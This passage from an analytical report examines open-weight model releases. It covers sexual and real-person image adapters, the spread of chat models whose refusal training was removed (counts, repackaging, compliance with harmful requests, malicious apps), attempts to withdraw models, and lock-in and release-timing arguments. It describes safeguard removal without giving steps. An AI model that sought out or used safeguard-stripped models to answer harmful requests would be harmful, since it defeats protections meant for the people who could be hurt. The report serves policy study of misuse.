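Where people share models also affects which kinds of variants appear. Among the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 11% on Civitai imitated real people, compared with 0.3% on the Hub. Users of both sites had access to the base models, so access alone can't explain the gap. Civitai attracts people interested in images, and its rules at the time allowed models of real people that the Hub's rules did not.

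By May 2026 the activity extended well beyond Civitai. Wang and colleagues found 23,947 image models on eight sites for uses that sharing sites prohibit or restrict. Of these models, 22,806 were adapters and about three quarters were for sexual content. Only 935 imitated real people, but this is not evidence of a decline from the Oxford figure, because the search used keywords to find openly advertised models and Civitai had banned models of real people in May 2025.

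The total also counts different versions and copies of the same model separately. Sharing sites had copied 40.76% of the models from one another, so much of the apparent repetition involved no new work. On SeaArt, 93% of the prohibited models came from Civitai, while on LiblibAI, a Chinese site, only 23% were labeled as copies. LiblibAI's users therefore made most of its adapters themselves, unless they were re-uploading many foreign ones without saying so.

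### Did the releases create the demand?

Some adapters clearly followed demand, because someone had asked for them. Civitai let users offer payment, usually a few dollars, for work they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 such requests from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 2,984 were for adapters, and users paid out on 84% of all requests. Nearly half of the requests were for explicit content, a share that rose throughout the period, and 323 were for likenesses of real people.

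Paid requests can explain only a small part of the supply, since Civitai had about 74 adapters for every such request. Most creators presumably guessed what people wanted from what was already popular. Wagner and Cetinic suspect a feedback loop, in which creators add popular tags so that more people will find their work, which makes those tags still more common. Ghosh and colleagues point out that an adapter remains available to others after the person who requested it has finished with it. In both cases, demand leads to a release, which may then create more demand.

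The timing of uploads suggests that the base model matters too. In August 2024 the German company Black Forest Labs published Flux, a better image generator that people could customise with adapters. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December, when 44% of Flux adapters there imitated real people. Flux probably made thousands of these adapters worth making, since interest in celebrities is unlikely to have risen so suddenly. But the evidence is only a coincidence in timing, and uploads had already been growing before Flux.

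A community needs more than model files. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions of non-consensual sexual images on two internet forums in the second half of 2025. On 4chan, one of the two, 75% of requests for resources were for tools that would let people make images themselves. Only 3.7% of all requests there received a reply containing an image or a resource. Of the 71 named users who began posting their own images during the study, 40 had previously been in contact with someone who gave technical help.

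That may mean teaching leads onlookers to start making images. But Medeiros and colleagues give no comparable figure for people who never started, and someone already determined to make images is more likely to seek help. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the named users may also be unusual.

This use of image models no longer depends on a single source. Hawkins and colleagues counted 2,804 people who had uploaded celebrity models. The most active had uploaded 975, less than 3% of all the celebrity models, and half had uploaded only one. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found links to 1,451 explicit models on a 4chan board, nearly all through one archive. About 63% of the models on that archive had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available to download.

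The base models are better evidence of establishment. Among the prohibited models in Wang and colleagues' collection that name their base, 57% use Illustrious or Pony. Other developers built both from SDXL, which Stability AI published in 2023, and they became popular among people who draw anime and cartoon characters. Most of this community's new adapters therefore build on a derivative of SDXL, and the community could probably continue without another release from Stability AI.

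It is much less certain that the community needed so many releases to reach that point. A good base model, cheap training and strong demand could have been enough, with the adapters accumulating afterwards. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar communities that received the same base model at the same time but different numbers of early adapters. They can't make that comparison with Civitai's records, because the communities that received the most adapters were also the ones that wanted them most.

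## What does the spread of models with their safeguards removed show?

Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a scam. People who have a model's weights can remove this training, and many of them publish the modified models. These models are the best-measured case of repeated small releases, because uploaders usually advertise that they have removed the safeguards and several groups of researchers have counted the models. Removing the safeguards only gives users easier access to what the base model could already do.

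The most detailed count of models with their safeguards removed is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security company 10a Labs. It covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and traces these models from their makers to the applications that run on them.

### Many makers and a few repackagers

The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 repositories and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. GPT-5 classified 30% as irrelevant, which left 12,360: 3,471 originals (models whose safeguards the uploader removed), 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merged models and 178 sets of harmful training data.

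At least 1,055 accounts made originals, and 61% of them made only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies and the largest alone making 36%. That account takes public requests, so users partly decide what it repackages. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also repackaged models.

Originals have an average of 2.4 copies each, but the number varies widely. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. The remaining originals average about 1.9 copies, and some presumably have none.

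Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies when they measure how many people build on a model, because re-uploads for home use would inflate the figures for small, popular models. But the copies matter for measuring persistence, because they remain in other accounts if Hugging Face deletes the original. Some also remain in the library of Ollama, a free program that downloads and starts a model with a single command.

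10a Labs had one opportunity to observe the effect of a removal, when the second-largest repackaging account disappeared from Hugging Face after the data had been collected, along with the 936 copies it had published. The study asserts that these models persist elsewhere, which is plausible, but it does not report how many of the 936 were still available from others. That can't be inferred from the average of 2.4 copies per model, because the models at risk are those with only one copy.

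Copies on other hosting sites are more direct evidence of persistence. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 text models without safeguards on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one of five other hosting sites. Users also re-uploaded more than 5,000 image models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned the models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

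10a Labs calls repackaging the narrowest point in the supply, since closing three accounts would remove more than half the copies. The effect might not last, though, because repackaging is largely automatic and anyone could redo the work from the originals. The three accounts may dominate only because they are convenient.

### The number of models and how easy they are to use

In late 2025 a programmer released a free tool that automates the removal of safeguards. People had published about 89 original models with their safeguards removed each month over the previous 22 months, and they published about 338 a month over the next four and a half. The number of accounts that had ever made such a model rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

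The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of originals in early 2026, and if that share held throughout, about 155 a month came from elsewhere, still well above 89. Interest may have been growing already. Some people may also have used the tool without saying so, since 38% of all originals are described in too little detail to identify a tool.

Supply also depends on which base models are popular. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new uploads in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. Qwen and Llama each account for about 30% of uploads over the whole period. The researchers attribute the change to Qwen's availability, not to a preference for Chinese models.

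Publishing new base models does not always have this effect. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that Qwen's share of uploaded models with safeguards removed rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterward. The share of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove. Another possible explanation is that Phi had fewer users.

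10a Labs searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and identified 1,643 applications that use or recommend a model without safeguards. Programmers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before the automated tool came out.

The researchers link this acceleration to easier packaging, particularly Ollama. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. One family of models is used in 499 of the applications, or 30%, mainly because it is in Ollama's library. Only 109 applications use models from the account whose 192 originals attracted so many copies, although those applications include some of the most popular projects.

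Applications took off before the supply of originals did, which suggests that the number of models was not what limited their use. An application needs only one suitable model, so hundreds more add little, but a version that starts with one command can save a programmer hours of work. The pattern resembles that of one of CSIRO's dung beetles, for which the release site mattered far more than the number released.

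However, timing alone can't show that packaging caused the growth. Better base models came out in 2025, and AI coding assistants made applications of every kind quicker to write. If applications built on ordinary open models multiplied just as fast, the growth would have little to do with models without safeguards in particular.

The evidence about Ollama has a similar problem. 10a Labs says the growth coincided with Ollama's "maturation" but doesn't separately measure when Ollama matured. Ollama is also a standard way to run any model at home, so many applications would mention it even if it had not caused anyone to build one.

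The dates may exaggerate the growth too. The researchers could find only projects still online when they searched, and abandoned projects from 2024 had more time to disappear. The data also stop about four months after the automated tool appeared, so they may miss later applications that use its models.

Even the most popular family in the applications is not clear evidence that ease of use drives adoption, because its creator both made the models easy to use and published a lot, with 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face. A stronger test would compare similar models that entered Ollama's library at different times and check whether applications adopted each one after it arrived.

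Sokhansanj found that compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories but received only 10.1% of downloads. The download share seems to contradict the packaging explanation, but it is almost certainly too low, because the account that 10a Labs identifies as the largest repackager received 21.5% of all downloads by itself. The discrepancy probably arose because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated models without a clear label as uncompressed. Hugging Face's figures also would not include downloads from Ollama's own library.

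### Why the counts differ

NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) reported that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models made with one removal method, compared with about 600 in 2024. It cited NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, as finding that these models now outnumber those made with other removal methods. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July, based on three tags.

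| Source | Latest data | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Text models without safeguards, including some that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories for text models that match a list of keywords, including "roleplay" | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies, merged models and datasets published since January 2024 | 12,360 |
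| NPR | May 2026 | Models made with one removal method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags | over 6,500 |

Repackaged copies make up most of the larger totals. They are 74.5% of the models that Lin and colleagues found, which leaves about 2,950 others. Without copies, the 10a Labs total falls to about 4,000 original and merged models. At least 4,609 of Sokhansanj's repositories contain GGUF files, the usual format for home use, so at most about 4,000 do not. The three studies cover different periods, but in each, roughly a few thousand distinct models account for all the uploads.

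The newest totals are the smallest because they depend on how uploaders describe their work. When Lin and colleagues tested a keyword search on models whose status they already knew, it classified 74% correctly. Their own method, which also considers the models and datasets each model came from, classified nearly 99% correctly. NPR's tenfold increase is also hard to interpret, because some of the growth may come from people switching from older removal methods to the one NPR counted, which became known only in 2024.

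Definitions have an even larger effect on download totals. The models that Lin and colleagues identified had about 179 million downloads. But seven of the ten most downloaded, with about 73 million downloads in total, are original releases from the developers Mistral and EleutherAI rather than altered models.

Sokhansanj reports 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 repositories, with figures missing for about a tenth of them. That is close to the 38.4 million downloads that a single mainstream model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had at the time. Five accounts received 60.6% of the repositories' downloads, so most of the releases contributed very little.

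Downloads may have grown since then. The developer of the automated tool says people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads, according to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times investigation from May 2026. The 3,500 figure fits 10a Labs's data if it includes copies. Those data imply that people had made roughly 800 originals with the tool by early March. At 2.4 copies each, the originals and copies together would come to about 2,700 repositories.

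### Availability and harm

Testing how models respond to harmful requests comes a step closer to measuring harm than counting the models people can obtain. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues ran a larger test, in which 84 models they had classed as lacking safeguards answered 69.3% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23.1% for 22 models with safeguards. Compression made little difference, so a repackaged copy is about as likely to comply as the model it came from.

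These tests measure compliance, not whether the answers would work or whether anyone has acted on them. The same is true of a demonstration NCITE gave members of the US Congress in April 2026. The chair of the House Homeland Security Committee asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to NCITE (2026). This shows that such models are easy to use, but not whether the answer would have helped a kidnapper more than a web search.

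A model also has to be capable enough for its compliance to matter. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, a recent open-weight model from Z.ai, wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, Stokel-Walker reports, a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request. Together these results make misuse more plausible than it was with the weaker models of 2024, but they come from laboratory tests.

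Applications give some indication of what people intend to do. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that safeguards would block. It classed the rest as ambiguous and had no category for harmless applications, although 16% of the total were tools for processing documents.

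GPT-5 made these judgements too, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. When Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to judge whether models had complied with a request, it agreed with his own labels 99.7% of the time, but deciding whether a programmer has malicious intentions is harder than recognising a refusal.

Human reviewers found a much lower rate in an earlier sample. Two security specialists working with Lin and colleagues read code and descriptions on GitHub and identified 229 applications that used models without safeguards. They classed 14, or 6%, as malicious and considered most of the rest benign. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling that the researchers labelled "not safe for work", including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The samples and definitions differ too much to tell which percentage is more accurate, so the 25% should not be read as a measured rate of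 criminal use.

Nor does an application necessarily have users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, or seven each on average.

Lin and colleagues have better evidence of use. They identified 52 websites that ran on models without safeguards. One, an erotic role-play service, had more than 14,000 active users, and 183 accounts on its discussion server mentioned paying for it. Journalists had reported that the service offered role-play prompts about child sexual abuse. The researchers also found 32 listings on three underground forums that advertised such services or taught people to set up their own.

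Reports of violent or criminal use are mostly anecdotal. According to NPR, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls received a recommendation for the automated tool. Neither report shows that a crime followed. NPR also describes legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and law enforcement simulations of possible terrorist attacks.

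Hugging Face's rules reflect this mixture of uses by prohibiting models designed for cyberattacks but not the removal of safeguards itself. Stokel-Walker found that in October 2026 the company took down a model advertised for offensive hacking but left up others by the same person.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, directly measured attempted misuse of image tools by putting a decoy image editor on Hugging Face that collected requests without producing pictures. The decoy received 1,081 submissions in a week, 73% of them sexual, although its page did not advertise sexual use, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. Nobody appears to have published a similar test for text models.

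A decoy works only when people use a model online rather than run a downloaded copy. Paid online access could make more use observable, at least to the company selling it. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one model without safeguards among the 529 on OpenRouter. By September 2026 a start-up was selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3 through a web page and a programming interface, with no robust identity checks, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Its customers do not have to download anything, so their use will not appear in the counts above.

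## Can a released capability be withdrawn or displaced?

Developers and hosting sites have tried to withdraw published models several times since 2022. Each time, some people already had copies, so the useful evidence of entrenchment is how soon those copies reappeared and whether anyone kept using them.

### GPT-4chan, June 2022

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, released a video about GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned this language model on three and a half years of posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan where racist and antisemitic posts are common. His bots had written more than 30,000 posts there in a few days. He also published the weights on Hugging Face. The company's chief executive at first defended keeping them up, in a user's discussion thread titled *Decision to Post*. After more complaints the company made users accept conditions before downloading,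 and soon afterwards blocked downloads altogether. Its staff explained in *Conditions for availability* that they could find no licence or access rule that would limit the model to research.

By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022). The Internet Archive had a copy by 7 June, four days after the video (*GPT-4chan Model*, 2022). Others shared it by torrent, which passes files directly between users. The original Hugging Face page listed checksums, short codes that let people confirm a copy was identical to the original.

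The block may have reduced use of the model, though the model remained available. Nobody appears to have counted downloads of the copies. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a programmer called v2ray announced two new models trained on 4chan posts and said one motive was that nobody had made a serious successor for a long time. One of the two uses a Mistral base model from January 2025, so the gap was at least two and a half years. The copies were easy to find and Kilcher's training data were already public, so the gap is more likely to reflect low demand after the controversy passed than the effect of the block.

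v2ray did not need a copy of GPT-4chan anyway. The new models start from newer bases, Llama 3.1 8B and the Mistral model, and v2ray trained them on different posts, none of them from /pol/. Anyone with the posts and a good base model can rebuild this sort of ability, whatever happens to a particular file.

### WizardLM-2, April 2024

A Microsoft team published two WizardLM-2 models on 15 April 2024 and deleted them a few hours later. The WizardLM team apologised on Hugging Face, saying it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output and would re-release the models as soon as possible. 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* that several people had already downloaded the weights and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face and GitHub.

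The models had an Apache 2.0 licence, whose terms are irrevocable, so copying them was legal as well as easy. OctoAI, a company that sold access to hosted models, kept serving the larger one, WizardLM-2 8x22B. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* described a surge of interest from people who presumed the model was toxic. OctoAI also had the testing company Vijil run the kind of toxicity test that Microsoft had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 and its base model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 89.46, with higher scores meaning less toxicity. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish a good result, but the model does not seem to have been unusually dangerous.

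Microsoft's team had also promised to release a third model, with 70 billion parameters, within days. It had not published those weights when it withdrew the other two models, so this was the only one of the three that the withdrawal kept out of circulation. Nobody had a copy to repost, and no official release seems to have followed.

Two years later the larger model was still available but not popular. The main re-upload, alpindale's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was downloaded 9,808 times in one month in mid-2026. In May 2026 the model was 240th in OpenRouter's weekly ranking.

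Mistral's own fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which was released the same week and stayed up, is a fairly close comparison for judging whether withdrawal reduced WizardLM-2's use. It had 6.1 million downloads by 23 May 2026, according to Lambert and Brand. That is an average of about 240,000 a month, or 25 times the re-upload's recent rate. The comparison is better than most because Microsoft withdrew its model over an administrative slip, not because of anything users did. It still exaggerates the effect of withdrawal, because the Mistral figure is a lifetime average that includes the busy early months, Mistral's version was the official one, and the WizardLM-2 total omits downloads of other copies. Withdrawal may have made the model less popular, but this comparison can't show by how much.

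### Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, when the model was nearly two years old and had many users. Runway had created this version with funding from Stability AI and was its original publisher. Researchers at Stanford had found images of child sexual abuse in the data used to train such models, and one of them, David Thiel, urged companies to withdraw the models that could still produce this material. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

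The removal broke software that fetched the model from Runway's address. In a notice about the takedown, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told users of one such tool to switch to another copy. Many people downloaded other copies. Longpre and colleagues list the most downloaded models among those created in the year to August 2025. A re-upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, with 2.4% of downloads, and an archival copy came fifth, with 1.1%. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, which came first with 2.8%.

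The ranking somewhat overstates the copies' popularity. The re-uploads had new creation dates, so they passed the one-year cutoff that Longpre and colleagues use to filter out automated traffic, and some of their downloads were probably automated. But Runway's address no longer worked, so somebody had to point each program to a new address. The number of people who did so is unknown, because one change in a popular program could redirect thousands of computers.

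Copies of Stable Diffusion v1.5 were still online in August 2026, including flishh's mirror, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. ZXC172, who keeps another copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, describes the model as several major upgrades out of date. People probably kept using it because moving to an unrelated image generator means finding or training replacements for their adapters.

This is the clearest case of entrenchment among the three, because the model remained heavily used after the original was withdrawn. But the attempt at removal was weak, since Runway took down its own page and Hugging Face let other people's copies stay. IEEE Spectrum names Civitai as another site that had hosted the model.

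### Where removal may have reduced use

In 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. The site deleted at least 50,000 of them, 404 Media reports, and by July users had put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Some users shared a program, also hosted on Hugging Face, that transferred Civitai models in batches.

These figures suggest that about a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on the largest alternative site within about two months. The true share is probably higher, because the search relied on an earlier list of Civitai's models and could not cover private collections or every other site. Even so, removal may have worked for many of the models. An adapter that imitates a little-known person may have had only a few downloads and no second copy. Once such an adapter is gone, anyone who wants it has to collect photographs and train it again.

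Most of the models in the archive used on 4chan had vanished from their original site at least once, which suggests that deleted models tend to stay available. But the archive contains only what somebody saved, so it doesn't show how many models disappeared for good. The deletions also left the base models and training tools available. Nobody appears to have measured whether people made fewer fake images of real people after the ban, which would be the best test of whether it worked.

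Withdrawing a closed model is far more effective, at least for a time. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that the US order of 12 June 2026 that cut off Claude Fable 5 came in an unpublished letter. The order also covered a second Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Customers had no saved copies of either model to use in the meantime.

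### Increasing returns and lock-in

A model can also lose its users to a competitor without anyone withdrawing it. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur explained why people sometimes don't switch, even when many of them would prefer the competitor. In his account, a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because they write guides, fix faults and build accessories. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption.

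Suppose that users arrive one at a time and choose between models A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, in each case by an amount g, and every existing user of a model adds r to its value for the next person. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of users so far, someone who prefers B will still choose A when

r(n_A − n_B) > g

or, equivalently, when A's lead exceeds g/r. With g = 20 and r = 0.5, the two models are equally attractive at a lead of 40, and one more user tips the balance. From then on everybody chooses A, so its lead can only grow. This is lock-in.

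Until then, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, depending on who comes next. This random walk is certain to reach a lead of 41 for one side or the other eventually, after an average of 41², or 1,681, arrivals. Neither model has to be better for this to happen. If one would have served everyone better in the long run, users may still lock in the worse one because of who arrived early.

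Users of different language models share many tools, however. Someone who improves llama.cpp for Llama often improves it for Qwen too. To allow for this, suppose that a fraction c of the benefit from each user also reaches users of the rival model. The shared part cancels out of the comparison, and the condition becomes

r(1 − c)(n_A − n_B) > g

The table keeps g = 20 and r = 0.5 and varies c.

| Share of benefit that reaches the rival's users | Lead at which the models are equally attractive | Average arrivals before lock-in |
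|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,681 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 6,561 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 160,801 |

When models share most of their tools, lock-in to one model takes almost a hundred times as long. A new model would probably arrive before then and restart the competition.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in several papers from 1990 onwards that lasting lock-in to an inferior technology is much rarer than Arthur's model suggests. They re-examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was faster. A wartime US Navy test that favoured Dvorak was badly controlled, and a 1956 government study found no advantage in retraining typists.

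They also objected to Arthur's assumptions that users consider only how many people have adopted each technology so far and that nobody owns either one. In most markets, the owner of a better product can subsidise its first users, and buyers can choose according to what they expect others to do. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore counted an outcome as a real failure only if people could have known at the time that a different outcome would be better and could have brought it about. Open-weight developers already subsidise their first users by charging nothing, and those users can switch later, which users in Arthur's model cannot do.

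### Mistral and Llama

The record of language models mostly supports Liebowitz and Margolis, since an early lead was not enough to lock people in. Mistral's models accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, according to Lambert and Brand. By February 2026, all European developers together, including Mistral, accounted for 4%. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% as Qwen's rose.

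Hosted use changed even faster. Llama fell from 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 to outside the monthly top ten in August. Lambert and Brand date the collapse to after Meta released Llama 4 that April. DeepSeek's models gained users over the same months, so it is hard to tell whether Llama 4 drove users away or a better competitor attracted them.

Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives. People who build on a model benefit more from its other users than people who rent access do. Builders can reuse training recipes, compare their results with earlier work and copy settings known to fit a certain graphics card. In Arthur's terms, r is larger for builders and c is smaller. Habit may also explain some of Llama's remaining share, since people who follow a course or tutorial that names Llama will keep making Llama derivatives until somebody rewrites the material.

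Meta kept this much of its share despite publishing few new models. Mistral kept publishing and still lost nearly all of its share, so steady releases were not enough to protect an early lead. This comparison covers only two developers, and other differences between them could explain the result. For example, Llama 3 came in a range of sizes, and the wider Llama family is older than Mistral's first model.

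These shares count only new derivatives, so they measure what people choose for new projects and are little evidence of what existing projects still use. If the total number of new derivatives per month had grown tenfold while Mistral's stayed the same, its share would have dropped from 57% to 5.7% even if no users had left. A company whose help desk has run on Mistral 7B since 2024 would not appear in the 2026 figures. Mistral and Llama may have kept many of their existing users, although most new users chose other models.

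Most people can easily replace a particular language model with another. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was harder to displace, probably because its users rely on adapters made for it. Language models share their tools, but that could change. If developers started selling add-ons that worked with only one family of language models, those models would become harder to replace.

Developers have kept their tools longer than their models. They moved from Mistral to Llama and then to Qwen, but still use the same programs and file formats to run them. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) argues that Chinese companies take advantage of this by giving away the weights and selling the services around them. Sharma compares this strategy to Huawei's telecoms business, whose customers became dependent on its equipment. The argument is plausible for a government that buys a cloud contract together with its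 free model. It applies less well to a company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, because that company can replace the model without anyone's permission.

Capabilities have been the hardest to displace. When Llama's customers left, they moved to other open models that did the same job, and the capability spread further. No withdrawal eliminated an ability that had a ready substitute. The abilities most likely to have disappeared are those for generating likenesses of little-known people with models from Civitai, because nothing else could replace them.

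### What hosts and governments can still restrict

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report comparing how governments treat open-weight models, assumes that nobody can recall published weights and proposes that developers assess a model's risks before deciding how openly to release it. This proposal doesn't address models that are already published. For those, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control on publication. The obvious chokepoints are the sites that distribute weights, the computers that run large models and the companies that use those models commercially.

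Distribution is the easiest to restrict, but the restrictions are probably also the easiest to evade. Hugging Face can block a model within minutes. A few accounts make most of the repackaged copies of models without safeguards, so blocking those accounts would inconvenience casual users. A determined user can still turn to a torrent or a foreign site, as GPT-4chan's admirers did. Removing models from the main sites would accomplish more for the largest ones, because fewer people will have private copies. At 16 bits per weight, WizardLM-2 8x22B takes up about 280 gigabytes, while GPT-4chan takes up about 12 and fits on a cheap memory stick.

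American law has so far left published weights mostly unregulated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered certain closed weights and excluded published ones. A stricter rule might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system regardless. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models, and what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on.

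Restrictions on computing power affect large models far more than small ones. At four bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, which requires at least 18 data-centre cards with 80 gigabytes each. Most people would have to rent them. US export controls have expanded from chips to remote cloud computing, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, so the government has a way to limit who rents such machines. A shortage of chips can also limit how many people a developer serves, even though its weights are free. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* gives the example of Z.ai, which ran short of computing power after it released GLM 4.7. But these controls will not stop someone from running an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop, and they become less effective as developers fit more ability into smaller models.

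Commercial use is probably the most controllable of the three, because companies have auditors, contracts and something to lose. National Law Review warns American businesses subject to export controls that they can risk a violation through the way they interact with a Chinese model. Hosting companies are exposed too, since they have to register, take payments and sign contracts with customers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that Europe's AI Act is more lenient towards open models, exempting providers of open-source general-purpose models from some of its obligations. A ban on commercial use could remove a model from much of the economy and reduce its share of hosted tokens to almost nothing, but it would have little effect on criminals or anonymous hobbyists, who matter most when the concern is misuse.

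According to a more sceptical assessment that Just Security published in 2026, export controls may cause delays but are unlikely to succeed once innovation spreads through open releases and the communities that adapt them. That seems right for capabilities that run on ordinary hardware. It is less certain for the largest models, because few organisations can run them and a government can identify most of those that do.

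Governments can also cut off the supply of new models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that alarmed foreign companies relying on its open-weight models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, judges that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it could. If it did, the Qwen models already published would remain on thousands of computers outside China. Developers would then have to decide whether to keep building on ageing Chinese models or move to newer ones from elsewhere, and their choice would show whether Qwen can keep its users without new releases from Alibaba.

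## Does the timing of a release matter if others will publish something similar?

If a developer withholds a model, the public goes without its capability only until someone else publishes an equivalent. The counterfactual delay is how much later a capability would have become available without a particular release. If the next equivalent would have come out four months later, withholding the model delays public access by at most four months.

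### Calculating the delay

Suppose that k rivals are working independently on an equivalent model, and that each one's waiting time is exponential with mean T. An exponential wait has the same chance of ending in any given month, however long it has already lasted. The chance that one rival has not published by time t is e^(−t/T), so the chance that none of them has is

e^(−kt/T)

The delay is also exponentially distributed, with mean T/k. With three rivals who would each take 12 months on average, the expected delay is four months. It has a 22% chance of lasting more than six months and a 50% chance of ending within 2.8 months.

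Many developers only postpone a release. If the developer publishes after d months whatever its rivals do, the expected delay is

(T/k)(1 − e^(−kd/T))

With the same three rivals, postponing a release by three months delays the capability by 2.1 months on average, and postponing by nine months delays it by 3.6 months.

Holding back a release causes a longer delay when other developers also hold back. If one of the three rivals does so, the expected delay rises from four months to six, and if two do, it rises to 12. A developer considering only its own choice may reasonably decide that a four-month delay is not worth the lost business, even though all the developers together could delay the capability for much longer.

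The exponential assumption is convenient but implies that rivals' schedules are very erratic. Suppose instead that each rival will finish at a random moment between 9 and 15 months from now. The mean is still 12 months, but the first of the three finishes after 10.5 months on average instead of four. T/k therefore underestimates the time until the first rival finishes when rivals work to predictable timetables.

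### When rivals learn from one another

The assumption that developers work independently is the more doubtful one, because they train models on one another's output. In distillation, a developer asks one model a very large number of questions and trains another on the answers. Published weights help rivals further, since rivals can study the model's design or start their own training from the weights.

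Withholding a model can delay similar releases by longer than it appears, because rivals can learn from a release. Suppose that three rivals would each take 12 months on average if they could learn from the first release, and 24 if they couldn't. An analyst who watched them catch up after the release would calculate an expected delay of four months. If the developer had withheld the model, the expected delay would have been eight months.

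Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, can also shorten the delay. Developers who distill the same closed model will tend to finish at about the same time, so when one has a model ready to publish, the others are probably close behind and withholding it may gain only weeks. Distillation doesn't require the closed model's weights, so it can begin as soon as that model goes on sale.

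Anthropic argues that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. RedMonk calls the accusations of distillation against Chinese companies unsubstantiated, and points out that Google, Meta and Anthropic all distil their own large models into smaller ones.

Rivals may also time their publications in response to events. In June 2026 Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the US order that cut off Claude Fable 5, and Lawfare considers the timing deliberate. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order could only have affected when, or perhaps whether, the company published it.

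### GPT-2, 2019

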